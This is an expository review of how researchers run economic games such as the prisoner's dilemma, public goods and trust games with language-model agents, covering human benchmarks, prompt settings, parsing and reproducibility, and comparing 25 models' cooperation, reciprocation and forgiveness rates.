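# Cooperation, Punishment and Norm Enforcement among Language Model Agents in Economic Games: How They Are Measured and Compared

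## The games and how people play them

Economic games are small decision problems that experimenters use to study how people act when their earnings depend on one another's choices. Each participant learns the rules, gets some money or points, makes a choice, and is then paid. Economists and psychologists have run such games with people since the 1950s, and in the 2020s researchers began using large language models as participants. In this literature, an LLM agent is a large language model that receives a game's rules and history as text and gives a reply that the researcher reads as a move. The move may be one of two letters, or a number of points to give away. Whether it counts as cooperative, generous or odd depends on the rules of the game and on what people do in the same position.

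Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Working hard in a team and paying tax honestly are examples.

Game theory's standard prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If people who care only about their own earnings play a social dilemma once, nobody cooperates in equilibrium. This prediction depends on the assumption about motives, because a player who also values the other person's earnings may cooperate without making a mistake in reasoning. In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) call the numbers in their games material payoffs and make no claim about how these relate to what the players want overall.

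How often the players meet also matters. In a one-shot game they meet once. In a repeated game they play several rounds and can see what happened earlier, so they can respond to a partner's past behaviour and have a reputation to protect. Experimenters sometimes use stranger matching, a halfway arrangement in which people play many rounds but face a randomly drawn partner each time. Players gain experience of the game but can't reward or punish a particular partner for what they did in an earlier round.

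### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tests twelve open-weight models, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models. Both papers use the same four payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

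| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Because it earns more whatever the other player does, defection is the dominant strategy, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Both players then earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

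Researchers write the payoffs as letters: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Most economists add 2R > T + S, which ensures that mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest joint earnings. The numbers above meet this condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. Without it, two players in a repeated game could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating, and defection would no longer be a clear sign of selfish play.

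The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player chooses the cooperative action.

Repeating a game can give players a reason to cooperate, but in theory not if they want only points and everybody knows when the game ends. In round ten of ten, such players defect because there are no later rounds to affect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, extends back to round one. People follow this reasoning only partly. By Affonso's account of the human literature, cooperation falls over the rounds and typically settles between 10% and 20% in the last one. When the end is uncertain, there is no known last round to reason back from, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. Rossetti (2024) compared theories of reciprocity with human experiments and found that the theories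 are good at describing the situations in which people cooperate but, in games without a fixed end, worse at predicting which strategies they use.

### The public goods game

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group and replaces the yes-or-no choice with an amount. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *E* and decides how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays *m* points to every member, the giver included. This *m* is the marginal per-capita return. Player *i* earns

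earningsᵢ = E − cᵢ + m × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The game is a social dilemma when *m*, the return to each player per point contributed, is below 1 but *n* × *m*, the total return to all *n* players, is above 1. In a common set-up, four players start with 20 points each and *m* is 0.4. A player who contributes one point gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6.

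If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 points and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps the original 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool holds 60 points and each player receives 0.4 × 60 = 24. The three contributors earn 24, while the fourth, who also kept the original 20, earns 44. A player who contributes little or nothing but shares in what others provide is called a free rider.

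With *k* full contributors in the group, a contributor earns 8*k* points and a non-contributor earns 20 + 8*k*. A player who switches from full contribution to none gains 12 points however many others contribute, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, and backward induction extends this to every round of a game with a known end. A lone contributor earns 8 points and two contributors earn 16 each. With three or more, contributors earn more than the 20 points each player would get if nobody contributed.

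With two players and an all-or-nothing choice, the public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *m* = 0.75 and each player starts with 20 points, T is 35, R is 30, P is 20 and S is 15. The larger game also allows partial contributions, so researchers can measure how much each player cooperates. With more players, though, a player usually cannot respond to one person alone, because withholding points from the pool hurts the generous members as well as the free rider. Some versions therefore add a second stage of costly punishment, in which players pay from their own earnings to reduce another player's.

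### Four games about dividing money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another. A dictator who wants only money gives nothing. Because the recipient cannot respond, the game isolates giving that is not motivated by fear or strategy.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer offers the smallest possible amount. Rejecting a low offer shows that the responder will give up points to refuse an unfair division. For example, a responder who rejects 20 points out of 100 loses those 20, and the proposer loses 80. A high offer is harder to interpret because it may reflect generosity or a sensible guess about what the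 responder would reject. Only a comparison with the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the division, helps separate the two.

In the trust game, a sender decides how much of an endowment to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A self-interested receiver returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing, although both could gain. The sender's decision measures trust, and the receiver's measures trustworthiness.

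The third-party punishment game adds an observer to the dictator game. The observer has their own endowment and can spend part of it to reduce the dictator's earnings, but gets nothing in return. The dictator has taken nothing from the observer. If the players meet only once, the observer cannot be punishing to avenge a personal injury or to secure better treatment later, so researchers use the game to study norm enforcement, meaning any reward, punishment, exclusion or rule by which players make others keep to a shared standard of behaviour.

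### What people do on average

Researchers usually judge whether a model is more or less cooperative than people by comparing it with a human benchmark, a published average or distribution from human experiments. The averages come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) covers 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) covers 27 public goods studies with 711 groups, selected from 349 that were screened. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pools 75 results from 37 papers. The standard reference for the dictator game is *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), and for the trust game it is a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin (2011). Papers on language models often cite these averages secondhand, so the last column of the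 table lists the work in which each number appears.

| Game | Measure | Human average | Meta-analysis of the game | Number as stated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one-shot | Cooperation rate | about 37% | Mengel | Affonso |
| Public goods | Share of endowment contributed | 37.7% | Zelmer | Affonso |
| Dictator | Share of endowment given | 28% | Engel | Bin Tareaf |
| Ultimatum | Share of the sum offered | 40% | Oosterbeek and colleagues | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
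| Ultimatum | Offers rejected | 16% | Oosterbeek and colleagues | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Trust | Share of endowment sent | 50% | Johnson and Mislin | Bin Tareaf, Affonso |
| Trust | Share of the tripled amount returned | 37% | Johnson and Mislin | Bin Tareaf, Affonso |

People are far from both the selfish prediction and full cooperation in every row. In the trust game, a sender who passes on 10 points creates 30, and an average receiver returns 37% of that, about 11, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even.

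The prisoner's dilemma figure is the least reliable of the seven, partly because human cooperation depends on the payoffs, and the studies behind the average used many different ones. Mengel describes a game by three ratios. Risk, (P − S)/P, is the proportion a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Temptation, (T − R)/T, measures the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Efficiency, (R − P)/R, measures the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. For the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, risk is 1, temptation is 0.4 and efficiency is 0.67. Risk is at its maximum because a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing.

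Mengel regressed cooperation on the three ratios in 73 games that people played once or with changing partners, and Gächter and colleagues report the coefficients. For the standard payoffs, that equation predicts a cooperation rate of about 31%. Gächter and colleagues then re-ran the regression on the 36 games that meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and their coefficients give about 26%. Neither equation explains much of the variation between games (adjusted R² of 0.35 and 0.17), so these are rough values. On these estimates, 37% seems somewhat high as a benchmark for the game with the standard payoffs, which is the game most often compared with it in work on models. The constant in Mengel's equation is also 0.370, but it is the predicted rate for a game in which all three ratios are zero, not an average over studies.

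Changing the payoffs can move the human cooperation rate much further than this. In one of the 15 games that Gächter and colleagues gave to 62 students at Nottingham, T was 12, R 10.8, P 4.8 and S 4.6. Players stood to gain little by defecting and lose little by being exploited, and 65% of choices were cooperative.

Researchers disagree about which payoff ratio best explains cooperation rates. Mengel found that risk best explains differences between one-shot games, and temptation those between finitely repeated ones, though the risk effect shrank and lost significance in the 36 stricter games. In a post for the LSE, she illustrated the risk effect with a television game show whose finalists choose to split or steal a jackpot. Someone who splits against a stealer gets nothing, but would have got nothing by stealing too, so cooperation carries no risk, and contestants cooperate surprisingly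 often. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied each ratio separately in experiments with a total of 1,993 participants. Only one result held throughout, which was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation gains more over mutual defection. Whichever ratio matters most, a human cooperation rate is specific to the payoffs used to measure it, and comparisons with models need to take that into account.

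The human cooperation rate also depends on the number of rounds. Affonso compares the 37% rate from one-shot games with the rates that models reach over ten rounds when they can see the history of play. People in repeated games have strategic reasons to cooperate, at least early on, that one-shot players lack. The human rate is a familiar reference point, but it isn't directly comparable to the models' rates.

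Average results in the other games also vary with how the game is set up. Zelmer found that people contribute more to a public good when the marginal per-capita return is higher, when they can communicate, when the group stays together and when the wording is positive. They contribute less when they have experience of the game, when endowments are unequal and when the experimenter first asks what they expect of others. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered a smaller share when the sum at stake was larger. They also found responders less willing to accept under the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible case. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's dictator-game data in 2014 and found the results sound with one exception. Engel had reported no significant effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give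 it, but the re-analysis found that this option markedly reduced giving.

The averages also don't describe people everywhere. Henrich (2000) compared how the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and a control group in Los Angeles played the ultimatum game, and concluded from the difference that culture may strongly affect economic decisions. *Social preferences across different populations*, a paper on meta-analyses of the ultimatum and dictator games, cites field studies in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both games. A model that matches the 40% offer therefore matches the average for the people experimenters happened to recruit.

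Two groups can have the same mean contribution even if everyone in one gives half of their endowment, while in the other half the members give everything and the rest give nothing. Bin Tareaf argues that the central results of the human literature are distributions and trajectories. The public goods game is the clearest case, because the pattern over time is better established than any single percentage. People begin by contributing about half of their endowment, and contributions then decline round by round without quite reaching zero.

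### Conditional cooperation

The leading explanation of that decline is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating more when others do. Chaudhuri reports in a survey of the field that many participants in public goods experiments give more when they believe the group gives more on average.

Such a correlation is hard to interpret, because someone who gives little may be selfish, or may be willing to give but expect nothing from the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) found a way to distinguish the two. They had people play a public goods game once, in groups of four with 20 points each and a return of 0.4, and asked for two decisions. One was an ordinary contribution. The other was a schedule of how much they would give if the others gave 0 on average, if they gave 1, and so on up to 20. The schedule was binding for one randomly chosen member of each group, so everyone had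 a reason to fill it in seriously. Because each line states what the others give, the schedule measures a player's willingness to cooperate without depending on the player's guess about the others.

About half of the participants were conditional cooperators, whose schedules showed them giving more when others contributed more. About a third were free riders, who entered zero throughout. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) later applied the same reasoning to groups whose members value the public good differently. Contributions had fallen in earlier studies of such groups, but without schedules, researchers could not tell whether people gave less because they expected less from others or because they disliked the inequality itself.

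A mixture of these two types is enough to produce the decline. Suppose a group has one free rider, who gives nothing, and three conditional cooperators, who each give exactly what the other members gave on average in the previous round. If the three start by giving 14 points each, the group average in round one is 10.5, about half the endowment. Each of the three sees the others give 14, 14 and 0, and so gives 9.3 in the next round, then 6.2, then 4.1. The group average falls to 7, then 4.7, then 3.1, though nobody's willingness to cooperate has changed. Real groups decline more slowly, since few people match the others' contributions so exactly.

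Burton-Chellew and West (2021) offer a rival account in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. They examined 237 public goods games and argued that players are "confused learners", who begin uncertain or mistaken about the game and give less as they find out that giving costs them money. Both accounts predict that the average contribution falls over the rounds, so the decline cannot show which is right. The schedules are stronger evidence because people fill them in without any history to learn from, but a participant who has misread the game could also produce a rising schedule.

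The method is easy to use with language models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tells a model what the other players contribute on average and records its answer. This shows whether the model responds to others, separately from how it behaves as a game unfolds. In self-play, where all four players are copies of one model and give the same amount, even a perfect conditional cooperator has no reason to change its contribution. Flat contributions over ten rounds therefore would not show that a model lacks conditional cooperation.

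### Why researchers play these games with models

Researchers study models in these games for two purposes, which call for different standards. Some want stand-ins for human participants. Teo notes that models are cheaper and faster to recruit than people, and if their choices resembled human ones, a social scientist could try out an experiment on them before running it. For this purpose, a model should match the human distribution, and cooperating more than people do is as much a failure as cooperating less. Others study the models because people have begun to delegate to them. Affonso points to software agents that negotiate, buy and settle disputes for people, who bear the consequences of an agent's disposition to cooperate or defect. Here the human average is only a point of comparison, so a purchasing agent need not match the human rate of rejecting 16% of offers.

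Games suit both purposes because their rules are short enough to fit in a prompt, their payoffs define what counts as cooperation, and decades of human results are available for comparison. However, models' training data also contains many accounts of these experiments, so a human-like answer may be memorized.

It is hard to infer a model's disposition from one game. Suppose a model offers half in the ultimatum game. If it also gives half as a dictator, the threat of rejection cannot be the reason, but if it gives nothing as a dictator, it probably made the ultimatum offer to avoid rejection. Contributions to a public good are similarly ambiguous until one knows how much the model would contribute at each level of contribution by others. Research on people has had the same limitation. In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van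 Hiel and colleagues observe that most earlier work linking games to behaviour outside the laboratory had used a single version of a single game. They combined several trials of three different dilemmas, with varying payoffs, and then related play to self-reported donations, commuting and other behaviour.

Affonso argues that a few variants of the prisoner's dilemma cannot separate a quirk in one kind of task from a general disposition, so his comparison uses 38 games covering coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation and risk as well as cooperation. His results support this argument to a fair degree. The 25 models hardly differed on coordination, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. High cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also did not predict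 soft bargaining, since the share that models demanded for themselves stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 however much they cooperated.

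## Turning a language model into a player

To play any of these games, a language model needs a program that sends it a prompt and turns its answer into a move. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to resend the rules and the history of earlier rounds for each decision, whereas a human participant reads the instructions once and remembers the earlier rounds. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text of the prompt to go on, and any detail of that text may affect its answer. The model also earns nothing, while human participants earn real money.

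### One decision, step by step

Affonso writes the prompt in three parts (rules, history and question), a structure that Akata and colleagues used in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). Here is a paraphrase of such a prompt for round 7 of a prisoner's dilemma. J is the cooperative option, which the model has to infer from the payoffs.

| Part | What the model reads |
|---|---|
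| Rules | You will play ten rounds with the same player. In each round you both pick J or F. If you both pick J, you earn 3 points each, and if you both pick F, 1 each. If your choices differ, the player with J earns 0 and the player with F earns 5. |
| History | In rounds 1 to 4 you both picked J. In rounds 5 and 6 you picked J and the other player picked F. |
| Question | Which option do you pick in this round? |

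The program sends the other player the same prompt, written from that player's side, and waits for both replies, so neither model sees the other's current choice. Suppose the first model writes a few sentences about the two defections and ends with "Option F", and the second also picks F. A parser, code that searches a reply for the move, finds an F in each. The program looks up the payoffs and gives each player 1 point, which raises their totals from 12 and 22 to 13 and 23. It then adds round 7 to the history and builds the prompts for round 8.

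Some games need several such steps in a round. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player chose between two groups and then decided how much to contribute. Players in one of the groups could then reward or punish other members. A run could therefore require up to 315 decisions. A run cost between $0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and $55.49 with o1-preview, which the researchers could afford to run only once.

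### What the model reads

Points have no value to a language model outside the game, so the experimenter must decide whether to give it a reason to pursue them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell every player to maximise its own total points. They argue that a game is a real dilemma only if the payoffs capture everything the players care about, and the instruction is meant to ensure that they do. The instruction suits their purpose of finding arrangements under which even selfish players cooperate. But a model that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading the instruction is following it, so its defection is weak evidence about how it would act without it.

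Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues leave the goal out of the prompt because they want to observe the tendencies a model brings to the game. But the model may then supply its own goal. One model may treat the prompt as an exercise in game theory and another as a test of good behaviour, and the experimenter sees only the moves and the stated reasons. When the model chooses a group, the researchers also ask it to reason about "the best strategy", which implies a goal without stating it.

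The names of the actions can suggest which one is respectable. "Cooperate" sounds better than "defect", so Affonso uses pairs of letters such as J and F or Q and X, and draws one of six pairs for each trial. Tewolde and colleagues call the actions A0 and A1 and don't name the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, however, name the public goods game at the start of their main prompts and then refer to contributions, punishments and rewards. Familiar words make complicated rules easier to follow, but they also make a memorized answer more likely. Neutral labels only partly prevent this. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash received only the labels A0 and A1 and four pairs of payoffs, and still identified the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

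Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list. Swapping the order of two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of the models Bin Tareaf tested. Affonso randomises the order in every round, so this habit cannot systematically raise or lower cooperation, but a model that always picks the first option will still cooperate about half the time and look undecided. In the prompts that Tewolde and colleagues print, the cooperative action comes first in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game. In their traveler's dilemma, where two players each name a number and the player with the lower number earns more, the least cooperative number comes first. A preference for the first option would therefore look cooperative in the first three games and uncooperative in the traveler's dilemma.

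The history is the player's only memory of the game. Affonso shows every earlier round, Tewolde and colleagues show the last three, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and Bin Tareaf show the last five. With a window of three rounds, a model cannot tell a partner who has always cooperated from one who defected in round one and has cooperated since, so a model that seems to forgive an early defection may just have no record of it.

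The content of the history also matters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show each player its own reasons from earlier rounds, which may encourage it to continue as it began. Their example of a player's record also lists its rank. If the rank is by earnings, it draws attention to doing better than others, although the rules reward only a player's own total. A model playing for a high rank then has an extra reason to free-ride.

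Punishment and reward work differently when players can recognise one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reassign the players' numbers in every round. A model can see that Agent 3 gave only 5 tokens and punish it at once, but Agent 3 may be a different player in the next round. As with stranger matching, the model cannot repay a particular player for an earlier round or build a personal reputation. In the reputation games of Tewolde and colleagues, partners change but each player keeps the same number, and a model reads about its new partner's recent games before deciding. In one version, it also reads about the games of that partner's earlier partners.

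Experimenters also choose how much to tell players about when the game ends. Affonso states the number of rounds, so researchers can compare a model's last move with what backward induction predicts. The prompts that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print give the current round but not the total, so contributions that stay high in round 15 don't show how the model would act in a round it knew was the last.

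Tewolde and colleagues tell the models that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game would last 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. They always run 15 rounds, to avoid the noise of random endings, and give each round 0.8 times the weight of the one before. The first three rounds therefore carry about half of the weight. A model that starts by defecting and learns to cooperate would score much better in an unweighted average, but they warn that this would evaluate a different game from the one in the prompt.

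Some researchers add a persona, a description of the character the model should play. When models stand in for human participants, personas can supply some of the differences between people. They are risky when measuring the model's own tendencies, because a persona can implicitly give the model a goal. Bin Tareaf uses a plain persona as the baseline and compares others with it. With a self-interested persona, two models stopped cooperating completely.

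### How the model answers

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one at random according to its probability. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is by making each token's chance proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is the model's original probability for that token. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and gives J, which means cooperate, a probability of 70% and F 30%. With the same prompt, the model cooperates in 70% of replies at a temperature of 1, 77% at 0.7 and 94% at 0.3. When the model reasons at length before choosing, the effect is harder to predict because every token of the reasoning is also drawn at random.

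Deliberating before choosing can affect a model's play as much as any of the game's rules. Telling one of the models Bin Tareaf tested to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. In Affonso's data, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each differed by two points or less from their versions with a separate thinking phase, possibly because the ordinary versions could also write out their reasons before choosing.

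A model writes from left to right, so its written reasons can influence a choice only if they come before it. In their main prompts, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask for the reasoning and then the decision. To check whether the wording mattered, they also tried a version that presents the game as a community project, but its printed prompts for choosing a group and for contributing put the decision first. At least for models such as Llama 3.3, which do all their reasoning in the visible reply, the check therefore changed both the wording and whether the reasoning could influence the decision.

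The required form of the answer can also affect the measure. Tewolde and colleagues ask for a percentage for each action and let the program draw the move, because models are poor at randomising. A player can thus be 60% cooperative in a single decision, which is impossible when it must name one option. Asking for percentages may also encourage such mixtures. GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as dominant but still spread its percentages to stay unpredictable.

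Some replies contain no move that the parser can read. Suppose this happens in 10% of replies, and the model cooperates in 60% of the rest. Its cooperation rate is 60% if the researcher drops the unreadable replies, 54% if they count as defection and 64% if they count as cooperation. In a repeated game, the researcher can't simply drop them, because the next prompt needs a complete history. The program must ask again, end the run or make up a move, and if it makes up a defection, the partner can defect in response.

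Bin Tareaf found that such a rule had helped produce a misleading result. In a naming game, 24 agents met in pairs and tried to propose the same name from a list of ten. Six models settled on a common name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement, apparently without any negotiation. But all agents had seen the names in the same order, and the program had replaced every unreadable reply with the first name on the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name, five of the six models needed between 75 and 129 interactions. Because both changes were made at once, it is unclear how much of the early agreement was due to the shared order and how much to the replacement rule.

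### The settings of four studies

The table compares the main settings. For Bin Tareaf it gives the baseline, from which the tests depart one setting at a time.

| Setting | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Affonso | Tewolde and colleagues | Bin Tareaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | None, but one prompt asks for "the best strategy" | None in the example prompt | Maximise own total points | Not given in the methods section |
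| Action names | Contribute, punish, reward | Random pair of letters | A0, A1 | Standard framing, no moral labels |
| Order of options | Fixed | Random in every round | Fixed | Fixed |
| History shown | Last 5 rounds, with own reasons | All rounds | Last 3 rounds | Last 5 rounds, as a table |
| Identities | Reshuffled every round | Same partner throughout | Same partner, or changing partners with permanent numbers | Letters |
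| Ending | 15 rounds, total not in the printed prompts | Usually 10 rounds, total stated | 80% chance of another round announced, 15 played | 10 rounds, announcement not described in the methods section |
| Persona | None | None in the main runs | None | Plain |
| Temperature | 1.0 (reasoning models use their own settings) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Deliberation | Written reasons before the choice | Visible reasoning, plus a thinking phase in some models | Step by step, except for one version of Gemini 3 Flash | Optional reason, Qwen3 thinking mode off |
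| Form of the move | One choice or amount | One option | Percentages, then a random draw | One choice or amount |

No two columns match, and the differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, GPT-4o contributed 13.7 of 20 tokens on average, and no player ever gave 5 or fewer. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot public goods game, it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. The payoffs alone do not explain this, because each contributed point returned more to its giver in Tewolde and colleagues' game (0.5) than in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game when all seven players were in one group (0.23). But one study told its players to maximise their own points, while the other gave them no goal. Tewolde and colleagues' game also lasted one round and offered a yes-or-no choice, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' lasted 15 rounds,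 allowed any contribution up to 20 tokens, and included rewards and punishments. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4o, one from May 2024 and the other from August. A single ranking of the two results would therefore compare the experiments as much as the models.

The Affonso and Bin Tareaf studies come closest to a fair comparison because both use the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs and play ten rounds. But they differ in temperature, in how much history they show the models and in whether they shuffle the options. Affonso's models also play against other models and fixed strategies as well as themselves, while Bin Tareaf's play only against copies of themselves. Any of these differences could cause a gap between the two studies' cooperation rates. To find out which does, a researcher has to change one setting within a single study and hold everything else constant.

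### What others need to repeat a study

A summary in the methods section is not enough to rebuild a player. Other researchers need the following.

- The exact model identifier, the provider and the dates of the runs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list dated identifiers such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and ran everything between January 1 and March 10, 2025. Their identifier for DeepSeek-V3, however, is deepseek/deepseek-chat, which has no date, so the provider could later put a different model behind it. For models that researchers run on their own machines, the numerical precision belongs here too. Bin Tareaf ran four of twelve models in compressed form and records which.
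- Every prompt in full, with an example of the history as the model sees it. The line with the player's rank, for instance, appears only in such an example.
- All the settings in the table above, together with the amount of reasoning allowed and the maximum length of a reply. Affonso allows 4,096 tokens for ordinary models and 16,384 for those with a thinking phase.
- The random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the program's random draws. Bin Tareaf's seeds fix the order of the agents, their pairing and the sampling of replies. With a commercial model, seeds can reproduce the pairings and the order of options, but the replies may still change when the provider updates the model, so researchers should also publish the replies themselves.
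- The parser, and its rule for replies it cannot read. Tewolde and colleagues describe moves as short tags at the end of a message in one appendix, while the prompts in another ask for a list of percentages. Their appendix of prompts specifies the form of a valid reply but not what happens to an invalid one. Only the code can settle such questions.
- The human figures used for comparison, with their sources. Bin Tareaf discovered two wrongly copied values in one human benchmark and corrected them before computing any of the reported distances.
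- A count of planned, completed and excluded runs, with reasons. Affonso's two designs add up to about 57,900 trials, but the dataset has 51,906, and the paragraph with these numbers does not explain the difference. If the missing 6,000 were random network errors, they hardly matter. If they were mostly long replies that ran out of tokens, the cooperation rates leave out the cases in which models deliberated most. Bin Tareaf reports no failed runs and names the one model that completed only part of the programme, though the public archive holds 8,220 transcripts for 9,115 runs.

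## Measuring cooperation in repeated dilemmas

Researchers need more than the cooperation rate to compare models, because two models can cooperate about equally often and still respond very differently to defection. In Affonso's ten-round games, Ministral 14B cooperated in 37.5% of its decisions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7%. But after a round in which the other player had defected, Ministral cooperated 24.1% of the time and Gemini only 0.4%. A partner can therefore exploit Ministral fairly often, whereas Gemini usually responds to a single defection by defecting.

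### Recovering the strategy

Researchers usually sort a player's decisions by what its partner did in the previous round. Reciprocation is the share of decisions following a partner's cooperation in which the player cooperates. Forgiveness is the share of decisions following a partner's defection in which the player cooperates. A player who ignores its partner has the same value on both. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in round one and then copying the partner's last move, has a reciprocation of 100% and a forgiveness of 0%.

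The cooperation rate combines these two numbers in proportions that depend on the partner. If *q* is the share of rounds that follow a cooperative move by the partner, then from round two onwards

cooperation rate = *q* × reciprocation + (1 − *q*) × forgiveness.

Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates 100% of the time with a partner who always cooperates and 10% of the time with one who always defects, although its strategy is the same.

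Some strategies cannot be told apart by looking back only one round. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the game, so its forgiveness is 0%, the same as tit-for-tat's. The two behave differently only after a partner defects and then returns to cooperation. If the partner defects in round three and cooperates in round four, tit-for-tat cooperates in round five and grim trigger defects. To distinguish them, a researcher has to pick out the rounds in which the partner has just cooperated but had defected earlier.

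Round-by-round results show patterns that averages hide. The first round shows how a player acts before it has any history to respond to. In the last round, nobody can punish a defection. If the players know when the game ends, one who cooperated only to keep its partner cooperating has no reason to continue, so researchers compare the last round with the one before it. They should also exclude the last round when they calculate reciprocation. Otherwise, in a ten-round game against a partner who always cooperates, a player who reciprocates every cooperative move except in the last round scores only 89% (8 out of 9).

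Low cooperation can also mean that a model has misread the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. A player who wants points and understands the rules should always cooperate. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 nearly always did, but Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated less consistently. Some of the older models' defections in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have been mistakes.

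### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

Affonso had sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, play one another, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each pairing. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each per game. The cooperation rates pool ten games, although one figure in the paper labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The others involve a shared resource that can collapse, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar worth visiting only if it is not too full.

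This pooling makes the rates harder to interpret. In two of the four prisoner's dilemmas, the temptation payoff T is 6 or 7 while R is 3 and S is 0, so 2R is not greater than T + S. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn as much as two steady cooperators when T is 6, and more when T is 7.

The table gives selected results in percent.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
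|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

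Affonso sorts the models into types by how often they reciprocate and forgive. Strict reciprocators, which include all the Claude models, cooperate more than 60% of the time after a partner cooperates and less than 10% after a partner defects. Grudge-holders, which are the Gemini 3 models, also reciprocate more than 60% of the time but forgive less than 3% of the time. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rarely cooperate after either move. Moderate and weak reciprocators fall in between. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a partner could gain by defecting against it.

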